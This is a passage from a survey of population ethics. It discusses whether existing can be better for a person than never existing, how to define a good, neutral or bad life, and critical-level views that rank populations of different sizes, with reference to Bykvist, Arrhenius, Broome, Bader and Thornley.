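It follows that existing is not better for Anna than never existing. The same reasoning, with "better" and "worse" exchanged, shows that existing is not worse for her either, even if her life is continuous agony. So if the argument works, it refutes Benatar as well as Bradley.

Premise 1 holds because "worse" is the converse of "better", so a comparativist has to deny premise 2 or premise 3. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2015), in *On the social and personal value of existence*, point out that premise 3 usually comes with a further claim, that a person who never exists has no well-being. We could accept that claim and still hold that something would have been better or worse for her.

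### Zero welfare and no welfare

The simplest way to deny premise 3 is to give people who never exist a welfare of zero. Melinda Roberts does this with the example of Nora, whose life is so bad that her welfare is −50. Roberts says that where Nora doesn't exist, she has no properties, and that an empty set of properties adds up to zero well-being. On this view, never existing would have been better for Nora. Matthew Adler tentatively takes the same approach, so that the interests of people who might never exist can count when we compare outcomes.

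Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think that Roberts contradicts herself, since she says that the non-existent Nora has no properties but also that she has zero well-being, which is a property. Ori Herstein objects more generally that having no welfare is not the same as having zero welfare, because only zero is an amount that we can compare with other amounts. Broome makes the same point by noting that logic has no temperature, but this doesn't mean that it is at zero degrees and colder than the ocean.

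*The Benefits of Coming into Existence* (Bykvist 2007) discusses Nils Holtug's argument that never existing has zero value for a person. If a person exists and nothing good or bad ever happens to her, her life has zero value for her. Nothing good or bad happens to a person who never exists either, so her non-existence should also have zero value for her. Holtug replies to Broome that temperature is different, because a thing needs certain properties to have a temperature of zero, whereas a life has zero value because certain properties are absent.

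A life with nothing good or bad in it may have a value of zero for the person living it, but that doesn't mean never existing has a value of zero. Someone who never opened a bank account has no balance, not even a balance of zero. Bykvist similarly objects to Holtug that something can be neutral for a person only if that person exists.

Holtug could reply that "neutral for Anna" just means "neither good nor bad for Anna", which doesn't require her to exist. Bykvist thinks this would have absurd results:

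- The number 6 would be neutral for Anna, since it is neither good nor bad for her. (Brogan put things "on the value scale" to avoid a similar result.)
- Suppose Anna never exists and Ben has a migraine. The migraine is bad for Ben and neutral for Anna, so it is better for her than it is for him.
- If everyone who never exists is at zero, we can achieve perfect equality only by bringing everyone who does exist down to zero too. Bykvist doubts that egalitarianism is so easy to refute.

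We could still assign Nora a zero when comparing policies. But we would then be deciding how to count her, and we would need some other reason to think that never existing is better for her than a life at −50.

### Denying that it would have been worse

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept premise 3 and reject premise 2. On their view, "better for" is a relation between two states of affairs and a person. They assume that a relation can hold only if everything it relates exists. The states of affairs meet this condition because they exist whether or not they obtain. But Anna, as a concrete being, meets it only if she is alive at some time.

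Since Anna does exist, it can be true that existing is better for her than never existing. If so, never existing *is* worse for her. But if she had never existed, the relation could not have held, because one of the three things it holds between would have been missing. So it is false that never existing *would have been* worse for her if she had never existed. Holtug also gives this reply.

Preferences work in a similar way. Anna may prefer her life to never having lived, but it doesn't follow that she would have been sorry if she had never lived. Bykvist accepts this about preferences but thinks that premise 2 holds for any sense of "better for" that concerns well-being. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suspect that the premise seems obvious only because we are used to comparing outcomes in which the person exists. For example, if the concert is better for Anna than an evening at home, then the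 evening at home would be worse for her if she had it.

They also have to explain why "It would have been better for Nora never to have existed" sounds sensible. They read this as saying that never existing *is* better for Nora, which implies that she exists. The absurd claim is that it would have been better for her *if she had never existed*, because that claim is about a situation without Nora.

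### Guardian angels

To explain what "better for Anna" means, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suggest imagining a guardian angel who cares only about Anna. When she exists in both outcomes, the angel prefers the one in which she has more welfare. The angel would also prefer that she have a good life rather than never exist, and that she never exist rather than have a life of agony. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz can't define "better for Anna" as "gives Anna more welfare", because they agree that she would have no welfare if she never existed.

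The angel illustrates a fitting-attitudes analysis, which explains what is valuable in terms of the attitudes we ought to have. On this analysis, one outcome is better for Anna than another exactly when we ought, for her sake, to prefer it.

They recognise a difficulty with the phrase "for her sake". If it means "caring only about what is better for her", the definition is circular. If it means something else, the definition may give the wrong answer. For example, feeling sorrow at other people's suffering might make Anna a better person, so we might, for her sake, want her to feel it, even though it's doubtful that the sorrow is good for her. They are inclined to accept the circularity, since a circular definition can still show how two ideas are connected.

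But the circularity is a problem when the ideas themselves are in dispute. A non-comparativist can say that the angel has no reason to prefer Anna's good life to her never existing, because if Anna never exists, the angel has nobody to look after. The natural answer is that the good life is better for Anna, which is what the non-comparativist denies. So the analysis helps to show that comparativism is consistent, but does little to show that it is true.

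The angel is more persuasive about bad lives. It is hard to believe that someone acting purely for a child's sake would be indifferent between creating her for a life of torment and not creating her. (Some philosophers accept the comparison for bad lives and reject it for good ones.)

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve raise a different objection. Suppose a couple know that any child they have will live in agony. While they are deciding, the angel says that it is better for the child never to exist. They decide not to have the child, and the decision becomes irreversible. On Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's view, it is no longer true that never existing is better for the child, because there will never be a child. It seems very odd that the comparison stops being true because the couple acted on it.

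Arrhenius and Rabinowicz could say that the couple didn't need the comparison to be true in the outcome they chose, only to know that *if* they had the child, existing would be worse for him than never existing. That seems to be a good enough reason, but it requires Arrhenius and Rabinowicz to change what they say about the angel and claim only that, before the couple decide, never existing would be better for the child if he were to exist.

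### Saying yes to both questions

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think both that existing can be better for Anna and that never existing would have been worse for her. They accept premises 1 and 2, and agree that someone who never exists has no well-being. But they think something can still be better or worse for such a person.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve argue from how we ordinarily talk about things that didn't happen. We readily ask how Pope Francis's life would have gone if he had married. We can also ask what would have happened if Vincent van Gogh had had a fourth sister instead of his brother Theo, although no such sister ever existed. And we can describe the further children Nelson might have had with Emma Hamilton if he had survived Trafalgar. If one of those children would have had a wonderful life, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve find it no harder to say that never having lived is worse for that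 child than to say that not marrying someone he would have been happy with is worse for the Pope.

On their account, to tell whether never existing is worse for Nelson's son, we only need to know how well off he would have been if he had lived and which level of well-being counts as equivalent to never existing. We don't need to know how well off he is in the actual world. If his life would have been above that level, never existing is worse for him. They replace premise 3 with the weaker claim that nothing can be better or worse for a person who exists in *none* of the outcomes we are comparing.

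The examples show that we can talk about people who never exist, but the Pope is not a close parallel. He was a real man, and a happy marriage would have benefited him, whereas we have only a description of Nelson's son. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say that a person, as we ordinarily talk about people, is a set of possible descriptions, and that the person may even be purely fictional. But we can describe in detail what is good and bad for Hamlet without believing that anything is actually bad for anyone.

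On some metaphysical theories, Anna would be more than a description even if her parents had never met. Timothy Williamson holds that everything that exists does so necessarily. If he is right, she would still have existed as a merely possible person, without a body or a life. David Lewis held that other possible worlds are as real as ours, so on his view she would have been living in one of them. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz doubt that Williamson's theory helps, since a merely possible person would have only merely possible well-being, and it is hard to see how being merely possible could be bad for her.

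In *Inclusive Ethics*, Ingmar Persson also claims that never existing is worse for merely possible people than having a good life. Bykvist and Campbell (2020), in *Persson's Merely Possible Persons*, reply that his argument is invalid as he states it, and that the premises needed to repair it are very doubtful. They add that we can make sense of our obligations about having children without giving merely possible people any moral standing.

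### Fairness to people who never exist

If never existing can be worse for someone, it seems we could treat her unfairly by not creating her. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve test this with two cases. In the first, Fiona and Georgina are both ill, and there is only enough medicine for one. Whoever goes without will have a lifetime well-being of 0, the level equivalent to never existing. The medicine would raise Fiona to 70 or Georgina to 69. Many people think fairness requires giving them equal chances of getting it, even though Fiona would benefit slightly more.

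In the second case, neither woman exists yet, and exactly one of them will. Fiona would have a well-being of 70 and Georgina 69. The possible gains are the same as before, so fairness should again require equal chances. But hardly anyone would think it unfair to Georgina if we made sure that Fiona existed instead.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that the good we do by creating someone may not have the same moral force as the good we do for someone who exists anyway, but they admit they can't explain why. This is a weakness, because non-comparativists can easily explain it by saying that if Georgina never exists, there is no one to lose anything. A comparativist could borrow part of this explanation by saying that only people who exist at some time can have claims on us. But then, even if never existing is worse for Georgina, that has little effect on what we should do.

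Most people think that dying is worse for someone than continuing with a good life, but that never existing is not worse for a merely possible person. Theron Pummer argues in *The worseness of nonexistence* that this ordinary view also has an awkward consequence. Suppose that whatever makes us the kind of beings we are, such as the capacity for consciousness, can be present to a very small degree. In one case, a being has just enough of it to exist and dies a moment later. In another, development stops a moment sooner and nobody ever exists. The ordinary view implies that somebody suffers a great loss in the first case and nobody loses anything in the second, though the two cases are almost identical. Pummer finds it implausible that such a slight difference could matter so much.

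We could avoid the jump by saying that death is a smaller loss for a being that has barely begun to exist. The loss would then shrink towards nothing as we approach the case in which nobody exists. This seems at least as natural as saying that people who never exist suffer a loss, though it means we can't measure how bad a death is just by the good years it prevents.

### Does the argument prove too much?

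In *Comparing existence and non-existence*, Greaves and Cusbert (2021) argue that the metaphysical argument against comparativism would also rule out comparisons that everybody accepts. The problem appears when we add a third outcome.

Existing without a migraine is better for Anna than existing with one. She would never have existed if her parents had never met. If facts about what is better for Anna don't depend on which outcome comes about, then even in that case it would have been better for her to exist without the migraine than with it. But by premise 3, nothing would have been better for her. It would follow that the outcome without the migraine isn't better for her even though she does exist. Since any of us might never have existed, the same reasoning would show that no outcome is better than any other for anyone.

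A non-comparativist can avoid this conclusion by keeping premise 2 narrow. In Bykvist's version, the premise is only that if one outcome is better for a person than another, it would still be better for her if the other came about. Anna exists in both migraine outcomes, so the conclusion doesn't follow from this version. But it is unclear why the comparison must still hold when one of the two outcomes comes about, but not when a third does. The most obvious reason for believing premise 2 is that what is better for a person doesn't depend on what actually happens, and that reason applies to the third outcome too.

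This leaves two options. We can say, as Arrhenius and Rabinowicz do, that what is better for Anna depends partly on which outcome is actual. Or we can say that one outcome can be better for her than another even if she doesn't exist. The published chapter, *Comparing Existence and Non-Existence* (2022), defends the second.

Greaves and Cusbert argue that existing can be better for a person than never existing. They treat "better for" as a relation between two possible lives, meaning two ways things might go for a given person, and leave the person out of the relation. "No migraine is better for Anna" then compares a life Anna could have without the migraine with a life she could have with it. Neither life has to be actual, so the comparison holds even if Anna never exists.

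They argue that comparativism is coherent. Their account doesn't imply that it is true, and they don't claim that it does. We still have to decide whether never existing is one of the ways things might go for Anna and, if so, where it ranks. If they are right, non-comparativists need an argument about value, because the fact that Anna would not have existed is not enough to rule comparativism out.

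### Good for her without being better for her

Bykvist thinks non-comparativists can keep much of what makes comparativism attractive. He distinguishes absolute benefits, which put a person in a state that is good for her, from comparative benefits, which put her in a state that is better for her than some alternative. Someone who wins the lottery and can finally lead a full life gets both. A dying cancer patient whose treatment eases her pain without ending it gets only a comparative benefit, because her condition is better but still not good. A fairly rich person who loses some money suffers a comparative harm but perhaps no absolute harm.

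A person can also suffer an absolute harm without a comparative one. Suppose I am forced to cause you severe pain, and I choose the least painful way of doing it. You wouldn't have been better off if I had done anything else, but I have still harmed you. Bykvist says that, in this absolute sense, creating a miserable child harms her and creating a happy child benefits her. Parfit likewise thought that causing someone to exist can be good for them without being better for them.

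One might object that nobody is there to receive the benefit when the parents act. Bykvist answers with a case of Parfit's in which someone leaves broken glass in the woods and a child later cuts herself on it. The person who left the glass harmed the child, even if the child didn't exist yet when they left it.

Bykvist doesn't think never existing can be an absolute benefit or harm. A benefit has to be something a person could receive, and nobody could be around to receive her own non-existence. So a child who never exists misses nothing, even though a happy child gains something from existing. This position leaves room for the view that we have stronger reasons to benefit people who already exist, though Bykvist doesn't defend that view. It also lets us distinguish contraception from late abortion, because only the abortion directly affects someone.

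This position doesn't fit the negation-related definition of good. If "good for Anna" meant "better for Anna than its negation", her existing could be good for her only if it were better for her than not existing. The indifference-related definition fits much better. Bykvist says that a life can be neutral for the person who lives it, for example if its good patches exactly balance its bad ones. We can then call Anna's life good for her because it is better for her than a neutral life would be. She could live either life, so we don't have to compare either one with her non-existence. This definition also keeps the connection between "good" and "better" that Bradley demands.

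### Bader's relation between lives

In *The asymmetry*, Ralf Bader gives non-comparativism a firmer basis than premise 3. Like Greaves and Cusbert, he treats "better for Anna" as a relation between two of her lives, but he concludes that the relation can't hold between existing and never existing. If Anna never exists, she has no life to compare with the one she has if she exists. Nothing in her absence could make it good or bad for her, either. The value of a life that nobody lives is undefined rather than zero.

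This version of non-comparativism avoids the problem with the third outcome. Even if Anna's parents had never met, her possible life without the migraine could still be better than her possible life with it, because there are two lives to compare. Bader and a comparativist who accepts Greaves and Cusbert's account therefore disagree specifically about whether a life can be compared with the absence of one.

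Bader explains his answer with the idea of conditional goodness. Anna's happiness matters on the condition that she exists, just as keeping a promise matters on the condition that you have made one. It is better to keep a promise than to break it, but this gives you no reason to make promises so that you can keep them. Similarly, if Anna exists, it is better for her to be happy, but this doesn't make existing better for her than not existing.

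The analogy is less convincing for a life of agony. We can avoid breaking a promise by never making it, and that seems like a good reason not to make one we are sure to break. Similarly, it seems that we can spare someone agony by not creating her. Bader agrees that we have a reason not to create her, but denies that this is because existing would be worse for her.

Piller (2023), in *Glad to be alive*, suggests how existing might be better for a person than never existing, even though never existing has no value for anyone. If one thing meets a standard and another doesn't, the first meets it better than the second, even if the second isn't the kind of thing that could meet it. An umbrella keeps off the rain better than a sieve does, and also better than the number 2 does. So if Anna's life is good for her and her never existing can't be, her life better meets the standard of being good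 for her. Piller claims this only for people who exist, so he doesn't have to say that anything is worse for people who never exist.

Zimmerman thought it odd to say that a hot stove is warmer than the number 2. It sounds less odd to say that the stove is better than the number 2 for heating a room, which suggests that Piller's inference works better for standards than for quantities. But a non-comparativist could accept the inference and say that it adds very little. "Anna's life meets the standard better than her absence" may mean only that her life is good for her and her absence isn't, which Bykvist already accepts. To establish more than that, Piller would have to show that the comparison gives us the same kind of reason as an ordinary improvement in someone's life.

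### What follows for the person-affecting restriction

Under the Person Affecting Restriction, one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Non-comparativists who accept this restriction can't say that a blissful future is better than a hellish one with different people in it. Arrhenius (2015), in *The Affirmative Answer to the Existential Question and the Person Affecting Restriction*, concludes that non-comparativists have to give up the restriction.

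Comparativists can say that the blissful future is better for the people who would live in it. But for Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, the problem returns in a slightly different case. Suppose that everyone who ever exists has an excellent life, and that the alternative was the same people with the same lives, plus many others in torment. The actual outcome is clearly better, but it isn't better for anybody who exists. The happy people are equally well off either way, and nothing can be better for the people who would have been tormented, because they don't exist.

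Holtug responds by weakening the restriction. In Arrhenius's wording, A can be better than B only if A *would be* better than B for someone who would exist if either A or B came about. If the tormented people had existed, the outcome without them would have been better for them, so the actual outcome can be better. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve don't need this change, because they can say the actual outcome is better for the people who were spared.

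Even the weaker restriction is hard to combine with other plausible beliefs. Arrhenius proves this with populations like the ones below. In these illustrative numbers, a welfare of 100 means an excellent life and a welfare of 1 means a life barely worth living.

| Outcome | Welfare of the original people | Welfare of a much larger number of extra people |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | they don't exist |
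| B | 3 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 101 | 1 |

1. Many people want to avoid what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, some larger population with lives barely worth living would be better. So suppose that A is at least as good as B, however many extra people B contains.
2. B is better than C, because the same number of people live equally well in each, and everyone in B is better off than everyone in C.
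3. If there are enough extra people, C is at least as good as D. The original people lose a lot, but a vast number of worse-off people gain, and everyone ends up equal.
4. It follows that A is better than D.
5. But A would not be better than D for anyone. The original people are better off in D, and the extra people in D have lives worth living. By the weaker restriction, A therefore can't be better than D.

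The last two steps contradict each other, whether or not comparativism is true. Comparativists also face a shorter argument, because they think D is better than A for the extra people as well as for the original ones. If an outcome is better whenever it is better for everyone, then D is better than A. Since C is at least as good as D, C is also better than A, which is the repugnant conclusion. Combining the restriction with comparativism makes this conclusion harder to avoid, although some philosophers had hoped that caring about how outcomes affect particular people would help them avoid it.

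Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think the restriction pays too much attention to who has the well-being. If well-being is what matters, we can compare two populations of the same size by rank, from the worst-off person to the best-off. At every rank, the person in the blissful future is better off than the person in the hellish one, so the blissful future is better. A non-comparativist can accept this argument too, because it doesn't compare anyone's existence with her non-existence.

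Comparing by rank ignores what each person stands to lose. Suppose that in one outcome, Charles has a well-being of 60 and Dan has 80, and Edward never exists. In a second outcome, Charles has 79 and Edward has 60, and Dan never exists. By rank, the first outcome looks slightly better, since its two levels are 60 and 80 instead of 60 and 79. But Charles is much worse off in the first outcome, and nobody has a similar complaint about the second, because Dan would not exist to make one. Some philosophers think that Charles's complaint should decide the matter.

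Bader rejects the restriction as too strong, because it rules out impartial comparisons between different people, and too weak, because a theory can satisfy it while treating people as mere containers for well-being that makes the world better. He instead requires that facts about which outcome is better consist entirely in facts about what is better for people. In *Person-affecting utilitarianism*, he argues that we must accept comparativism if we want to add up everyone's well-being in this person-affecting way even when the number of people varies.

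Because Bader rejects comparativism, he can compare outcomes only when they contain the same number of people. He can compare the blissful future with the hellish one, but he can't say that a town of ten thousand happy people is better than the same town with nobody in it, or that the empty town is better than one with ten thousand people in agony.

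## What makes a life good, neutral or bad

Someone who denies that existing can be better for Anna than never existing can still say that Anna has a good life, but it is less clear what "good" then means. Parfit wrote in 1984, "If a certain kind of life is good, it is better than nothing." In *Better than nothing*, Brown (2023) asks what "nothing" could refer to here. He wants to define a life's valence, which is whether the life is good, bad or neutral for the person who lives it.

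In ordinary speech, "better than nothing" is easy to understand. If the ketchup has run out and you say that vinegar is better than nothing, you mean that chips with vinegar are better than chips alone. We can judge the last part of a life in the same way. A dying man who thinks another month of pain would be worse than nothing is comparing his life with that month to his life without it. Parfit thought that if we can judge parts of lives like this, we can judge whole lives too. But as Brown points out, a whole life isn't added to anything. We could let "nothing" refer to an abstract object, such as the empty set, but that isn't a life anyone could live.

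### Why the zero matters

For many purposes we don't need to know which lives are neutral. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, says that the benefit of continuing to live is the difference between how good your life will be overall if you go on and if you die now. If the longer life scores 70 and the shorter one 50, the benefit is 20, and adding a thousand to both scores would not change it.

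Asking whether a life is worth starting is different, because there is no second life to subtract. We have to know which score counts as zero. Here are three lives measured on a scale whose own zero means nothing:

| Life | Score | Value if 20 is neutral | Value if 40 is neutral | Value if 60 is neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | +50 | +30 | +10 |
| B | 50 | +30 | +10 | −10 |
| C | 30 | +10 | −10 | −30 |
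| All three together | | +90 | +30 | −30 |

Life A is better than life B by 20, and B is better than C by 20, wherever the neutral level is set. But all three lives are good if the neutral level is 20, and only A is good if it is 60. Anyone who ranks populations by total well-being also needs the neutral level to decide whether a world with these three people is better than a world with nobody.

Where the neutral point lies also affects practical estimates of the benefit of saving a life. Dupret and Plant (2026), in *Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes*, consider saving someone who will live another 30 years with a well-being of 7 out of 10. If 5 is neutral, each year adds 2 points and the total benefit is 60. If 2 is neutral, the total is 150. Well-being surveys measure only the level in each year, so to calculate the benefit we also need to know the level at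 which another year adds nothing.

Surveys of the public have produced estimates of the neutral point ranging from 0.56 to 6.05. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the questions. In one British pilot survey, the answer was 1.26 when the question was at what point life is no longer worth living, and 5.30 when it was where satisfaction and dissatisfaction balance. We need to decide what makes a life neutral before more surveys can help us determine which of these is the right zero.

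### Never existing as the zero

On the most literal reading of Parfit, a life is good if it is better for the person than never existing. For those who accept such comparisons, this definition correctly implies that a life of unbroken agony is bad, because never existing would have been better. Brown and other non-comparativists reject these comparisons. If they are right, the definition implies that no life is good, bad or neutral, however wonderful or terrible it is.

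His other objection is that the definition conflates whether a life is bad with whether creating the person harmed them. Annabelle has a wretched life and resents her parents, who could have foreseen this when they conceived her. It seems coherent to say that her life is bad but that her parents did not harm her by creating her, since she could not have had a better life by never existing. The definition makes this a contradiction. That counts heavily against the definition, because most of us are much surer that Annabelle's life is bad than we are of any theory about never existing.

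### More good than bad

Perhaps a good life is one that contains more good than bad. Jeremy Bentham held that the value of a life was its total pleasure minus its total pain. On this view, a life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain has a value of +4, so it is good. "Nothing" means a balance of zero.

This fails if pain counts for more than pleasure. Suppose it takes two units of pleasure to make up for one of pain. The life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain then has a value of 12 − 16 = −4, while a life with 1 unit of pleasure and 2 of pain has a value of 1 − 4 = −3. The first life would be good because it contains more pleasure than pain, and the second would be bad, even though the first is worse.

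Brown doubts that we understand what it means to compare how good the pleasure in a life is with how bad the pain is, rather than comparing their amounts. To him, this sounds like saying that an elephant is more large than a mouse is small. We could say that the pleasure outweighs the pain if a life containing just those amounts is good overall, but that would use the idea of a good life to define a good life.

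A better repair is to compare the life with an empty one, a standard Broome took from Parfit. The life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain is worse than an empty life, so it is bad. Those who share Broome's doubts about this standard may think that an empty life, such as one spent entirely in a coma, is bad. Brown answers that they must then think it contains something bad, perhaps the lack of pleasure, in which case it isn't empty. This is fair, but they would then have to measure how much pleasure a life lacks, which is an odd thing to measure.

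Both versions also assume that we can sort the contents of a life into good and bad. If well-being depends on what it is rational to prefer, we may not be able to. A woman might reasonably prefer a bigger house if she has many friends nearby and a smaller one if she has no friends. Extra rooms are then neither a good nor a bad component of her life.

### A life that is always neutral

A third approach starts with moments. Broome (2004), in *A Life Worth Living*, defines a level of well-being at which extending someone's life is exactly as good for her as not extending it. Bykvist (2007), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ethically Neutral*, shows how to build a definition from this idea:

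1. A person's life is neutral at a time if ending then would be equally good for her as continuing in the same way.
2. A life is constantly neutral if it is neutral at every time.
3. A life is good for a person if it is better for her than a constantly neutral life, bad if it is worse, and neutral if it is equally good.

Every step compares one life with another, so we can call Annabelle's life bad without deciding whether her parents harmed her by creating her.

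The definition also helps classify life in a coma. If a long coma is no better or worse for someone than a short one, her life is neutral. Anyone who thinks a shorter coma would be better for her must think her life gets worse as it goes on, and can call it bad. Broome suspects that a constantly neutral life would be about as poor as life in a coma, and that it would be better if such a life never started. Bykvist replies that such a life can't be bad for the person, because if it were, she would be better off dying sooner and her life would not be neutral. It could only be bad that the world contains such a life, which is a question about the critical level.

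This definition fails if a life is as good as its average pleasure. Suppose two people feel steady pleasure all their lives, one intensely and the other faintly. Another year of the same makes neither life better, so both lives are constantly neutral, although one is better than the other. We could choose one as the standard, but Brown points out that the choice would be arbitrary, and it would determine whether the lives ranked between them are good or bad.

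Giving up this theory of well-being may not be much of a loss, because the theory also implies that someone whose pleasures are slightly weaker in the second half of her life would have been better off dying halfway through.

### The shape of a life

Brown is most interested in definitions based on how the value of a life changes over time. We can picture this as a line on a graph, whose height at each moment shows how good the whole life would have been if it had ended then. The line rises during good periods and falls during bad ones. If someone is in pain all her life but the pain slowly fades, each day still adds some pain, so her line keeps falling, though less and less steeply.

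A life is good if its line ends higher than it started, bad if it ends lower, and neutral if it ends at the same level. The line of someone with an unhappy childhood might fall from 0 to −10 by the age of twelve and then climb to +30 by the time she dies. Her life is good because +30 is higher than 0, and we can say so without sorting its contents into good and bad.

Strictly, a life has no value at its first moment, because a life that ended there would have no length. Brown therefore uses the value that the life approaches as we imagine it ending earlier and earlier. He explains this with the example of a woman who loses her legs in a car accident and decides that her future is still better than nothing. She is comparing her whole life with the part she had lived before the accident. If we ask the same question at earlier and earlier points in her life, the part already lived shrinks towards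 nothing, and the question about her future becomes one about her whole life. This comes close to giving Parfit's phrase a literal meaning.

The definition fails when lives start at different levels. If one life rises from 0 to 1 and another stays at 2, the first counts as good and the second as neutral, even though the second is better.

Brown proves that every definition based only on such graphs fails for some possible theory of well-being. One such theory has an endless ladder of flat lives, one at every whole number: …, −1, 0, 1, 2, …. The numbers are arbitrary, so moving every life up one rung leaves the ladder unchanged. The definition must therefore put all these lives in the same category. They can't all be neutral, because some are better than others. They can't all be good, because the neutral level would have to be below every rung and the ladder has no bottom. They can't all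 be bad either, because the ladder has no top.

He can avoid this result by requiring that all lives start at the same value. This is plausible, since two lives of 80 seconds can't differ in value nearly as much as two lives of 80 years. If we also assume that at least one possible life is flat, comparing a life with its own start always gives the same answer as comparing it with a constantly neutral life.

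But some theories of well-being don't meet the requirement. A woman might prefer that her conception had not resulted from a sexual assault, even if she would never have learned about it. This fact stays the same however short we imagine her life to be. If her preferences determine her well-being, a life with that origin and a life without it may never approach the same value. Brown suggests that her preference may not be about her own life, but he doubts that this answer works for every such case.

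He concludes that probably no definition of a good life fits every reasonable theory of well-being. This is a problem for anyone who wants to settle whether adding good lives improves the world without deciding what makes a life go well. We could instead treat "good life" as a basic idea that needs no definition, but we would have to locate the zero point by intuition.

### Is being alive good in itself?

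Nagel thought that if we set aside everything that makes a life better or worse, what remains is "emphatically positive". On his view, experience itself is good, so a life with nothing else good or bad in it has positive value, and a life with somewhat more bad than good in it can still be worth living. Lee argues in *The Neutrality of Life* that being alive has no value of its own, by asking how any such value could depend on the length of a life.

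The value of a life might grow in proportion to its length. If so, an endless life containing only neutral, grey experiences has infinite value and is better than an excellent life of 73 years, or even one of 999,999,999,999,999 years.

Or every life might get the same bonus, however long it is. The bonus must be large to outweigh 73 years in which the bad exceeds the good. A one-minute life would then count as worth living even if it contained nearly all the badness that the bonus can outweigh. That minute would be about 38 million times as bad as an average minute of the longer life.

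The remaining option is a bonus that grows with the length of a life but never exceeds some ceiling. Suppose the ceiling is 148 and a life of 73 years gets half of that. Lee's formula then gives a life of one year a bonus of 2.

| Life | Value of its contents | Value of being alive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless and grey | 0 | 148 | 148 |
| Good, 73 years | just under +74 | 74 | just under 148 |
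| Bad, 73 years | just above −74 | 74 | just above 0 |
| Awful, 1 year | just above −2 | 2 | just above 0 |

The endless grey life is slightly better than the good one. The awful year is also worth living, although it is nearly twice as bad as an average year of the long bad life. A slower-growing bonus makes the grey life even better, and a faster-growing one allows short lives to be even more awful and still be worth living.

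Someone who agrees with Nagel might accept the result about the awful year, because that life contains far less total suffering than the long bad one. The result about the grey life is harder to accept. The bonus could depend on how many good things a life contains, but Lee asks why we should then attribute the value to being alive rather than to those things. The bonus could also be tiny, but then it would hardly ever make a bad life worth living, which was the reason for believing in it.

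### Lives that are neither good, bad nor neutral

If there is exactly one neutral level, a good life and a bad one can differ by as little as a hangnail. Gustafsson avoids this by adding a fourth category, "undistinguished", for things that have a place among the things we evaluate but are not good, bad or neutral. Anything we can't rank against a neutral thing must be undistinguished, because good things are better than neutral things, bad things are worse, and neutral things are equal to each other.

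He suggests that being alive at all is an undistinguished part of every life. We can picture values as points on a map, with goodness running north and undistinguishedness running east. One point is better than another if it is further north by more than the two differ from east to west. If the east–west difference is at least as large as the north–south one, neither point is better. The neutral point is at the origin, and we can suppose that every life lies 5 steps to the east of it:

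- A life at +8 is good, since 8 is more than 5, and a life at −8 is bad.
- Lives at +3 and +1 are both undistinguished, because neither is far enough north to be better than the neutral point.
- The life at +3 is still better than the life at +1, since they are equally far east.

On this view, no life is neutral, and a small improvement need not make an undistinguished life good. This seems right for a life of a few faintly pleasant seconds, which is too short to be good even though nothing in it is bad. Rabinowicz (2022) reaches a similar position in *Personalized Neutral-Range Utilitarianism with Incommensurable Lives* by comparing lives with non-existence. He argues that if we can't rank some lives against never existing, no life is exactly as good as never existing, and that even a barely good life must be significantly better than any bad one.

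In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Thornley objects to what happens when we add up many such lives. Suppose ten people have wonderful lives worth +1,000 in total, and ten others have terrible lives worth −1,000. Adding 400 blank lives, with nothing good or bad in them, to the wonderful group moves it 2,000 steps further east. That equals the difference in goodness between the groups, so the wonderful group with the blank lives added is no longer better than the terrible group. Gustafsson says such results shouldn't seem strange for very short lives once we accept that those lives are undistinguished. But the blank lives give us a reason not to accept this, since it is hard to see how lives with nothing in them could cancel so much happiness.

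Thornley proposes instead that there is often no precise rate at which good things make up for bad ones. For example, it might take from one to three units of pleasure to outweigh a unit of pain. The life with 12 units of pleasure and 8 of pain is then worth +4 at one end of the range and −12 at the other, so it is neither better nor worse than a blank life. A blank life is worth 0 at every rate, so it doesn't cancel out anything good or bad. This seems to put the imprecision in the right place, because we are usually unsure about lives that mix great joys with great miseries, not lives with neither.

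## Whether adding people makes the world better or worse

To judge whether the world is better for containing certain people, we need to know more than whether their lives are good for them. We also need a population axiology, which is a theory that ranks populations, including populations of different sizes.

### Adding up lives

The simplest theories give each life a score and add up the scores. Let w be a person's lifetime welfare, with 0 for a neutral life, and let c be the critical level, at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. Each person then contributes w − c:

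value of a population = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c)

On the total view, c is 0, so every good life improves the world. If c is positive, a life can be good for the person living it and still make the world worse. Thornley compares a world of one person with a welfare of 5 and a world of three people with a welfare of 2 each. If c is 0, the worlds score 5 and 6, so the world with three people is better. If c is 4, they score 1 and −6, so the world with one person is better.

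An earlier draft, Thornley's *Neutral-Set Views and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, sets out several assumptions on which the formula rests. One is that whether Anna's life improves the world doesn't depend on who else exists. People who rank worlds by average welfare have to reject this. If Anna's welfare would be 50, adding her raises the average when everyone else is at 40 and lowers it when everyone else is at 60. But on their view, we might have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were before deciding whether it is good for Anna to be born, which is a strong reason to keep the assumption.

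### What each critical level costs

The table gives the value of four populations at two critical levels.

| | Ten people at 100 | 1,001 people at 1 | One person at −100 | 27 people at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 1,000 | 1,001 | −100 | 27 |
| c = 5 | 950 | −4,004 | −105 | −108 |

On the total view, 1,001 lives barely worth living are better than ten wonderful ones. However many wonderful lives there are, some larger number of lives barely worth living will have a higher total of wellbeing. The view therefore implies Parfit's repugnant conclusion. Some defenders of the total view, such as Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, accept this conclusion.

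Raising c to 5 avoids this result, since each life at 1 now subtracts 4. But adding 27 people whose lives are slightly good for them is then worse than adding one person in agony. Gustaf Arrhenius named this the sadistic conclusion. If c is below 0, adding some bad lives makes the world better. At a c of −5, a life at −1 adds 4, so enough mildly bad lives are better than any given population of wonderful ones.

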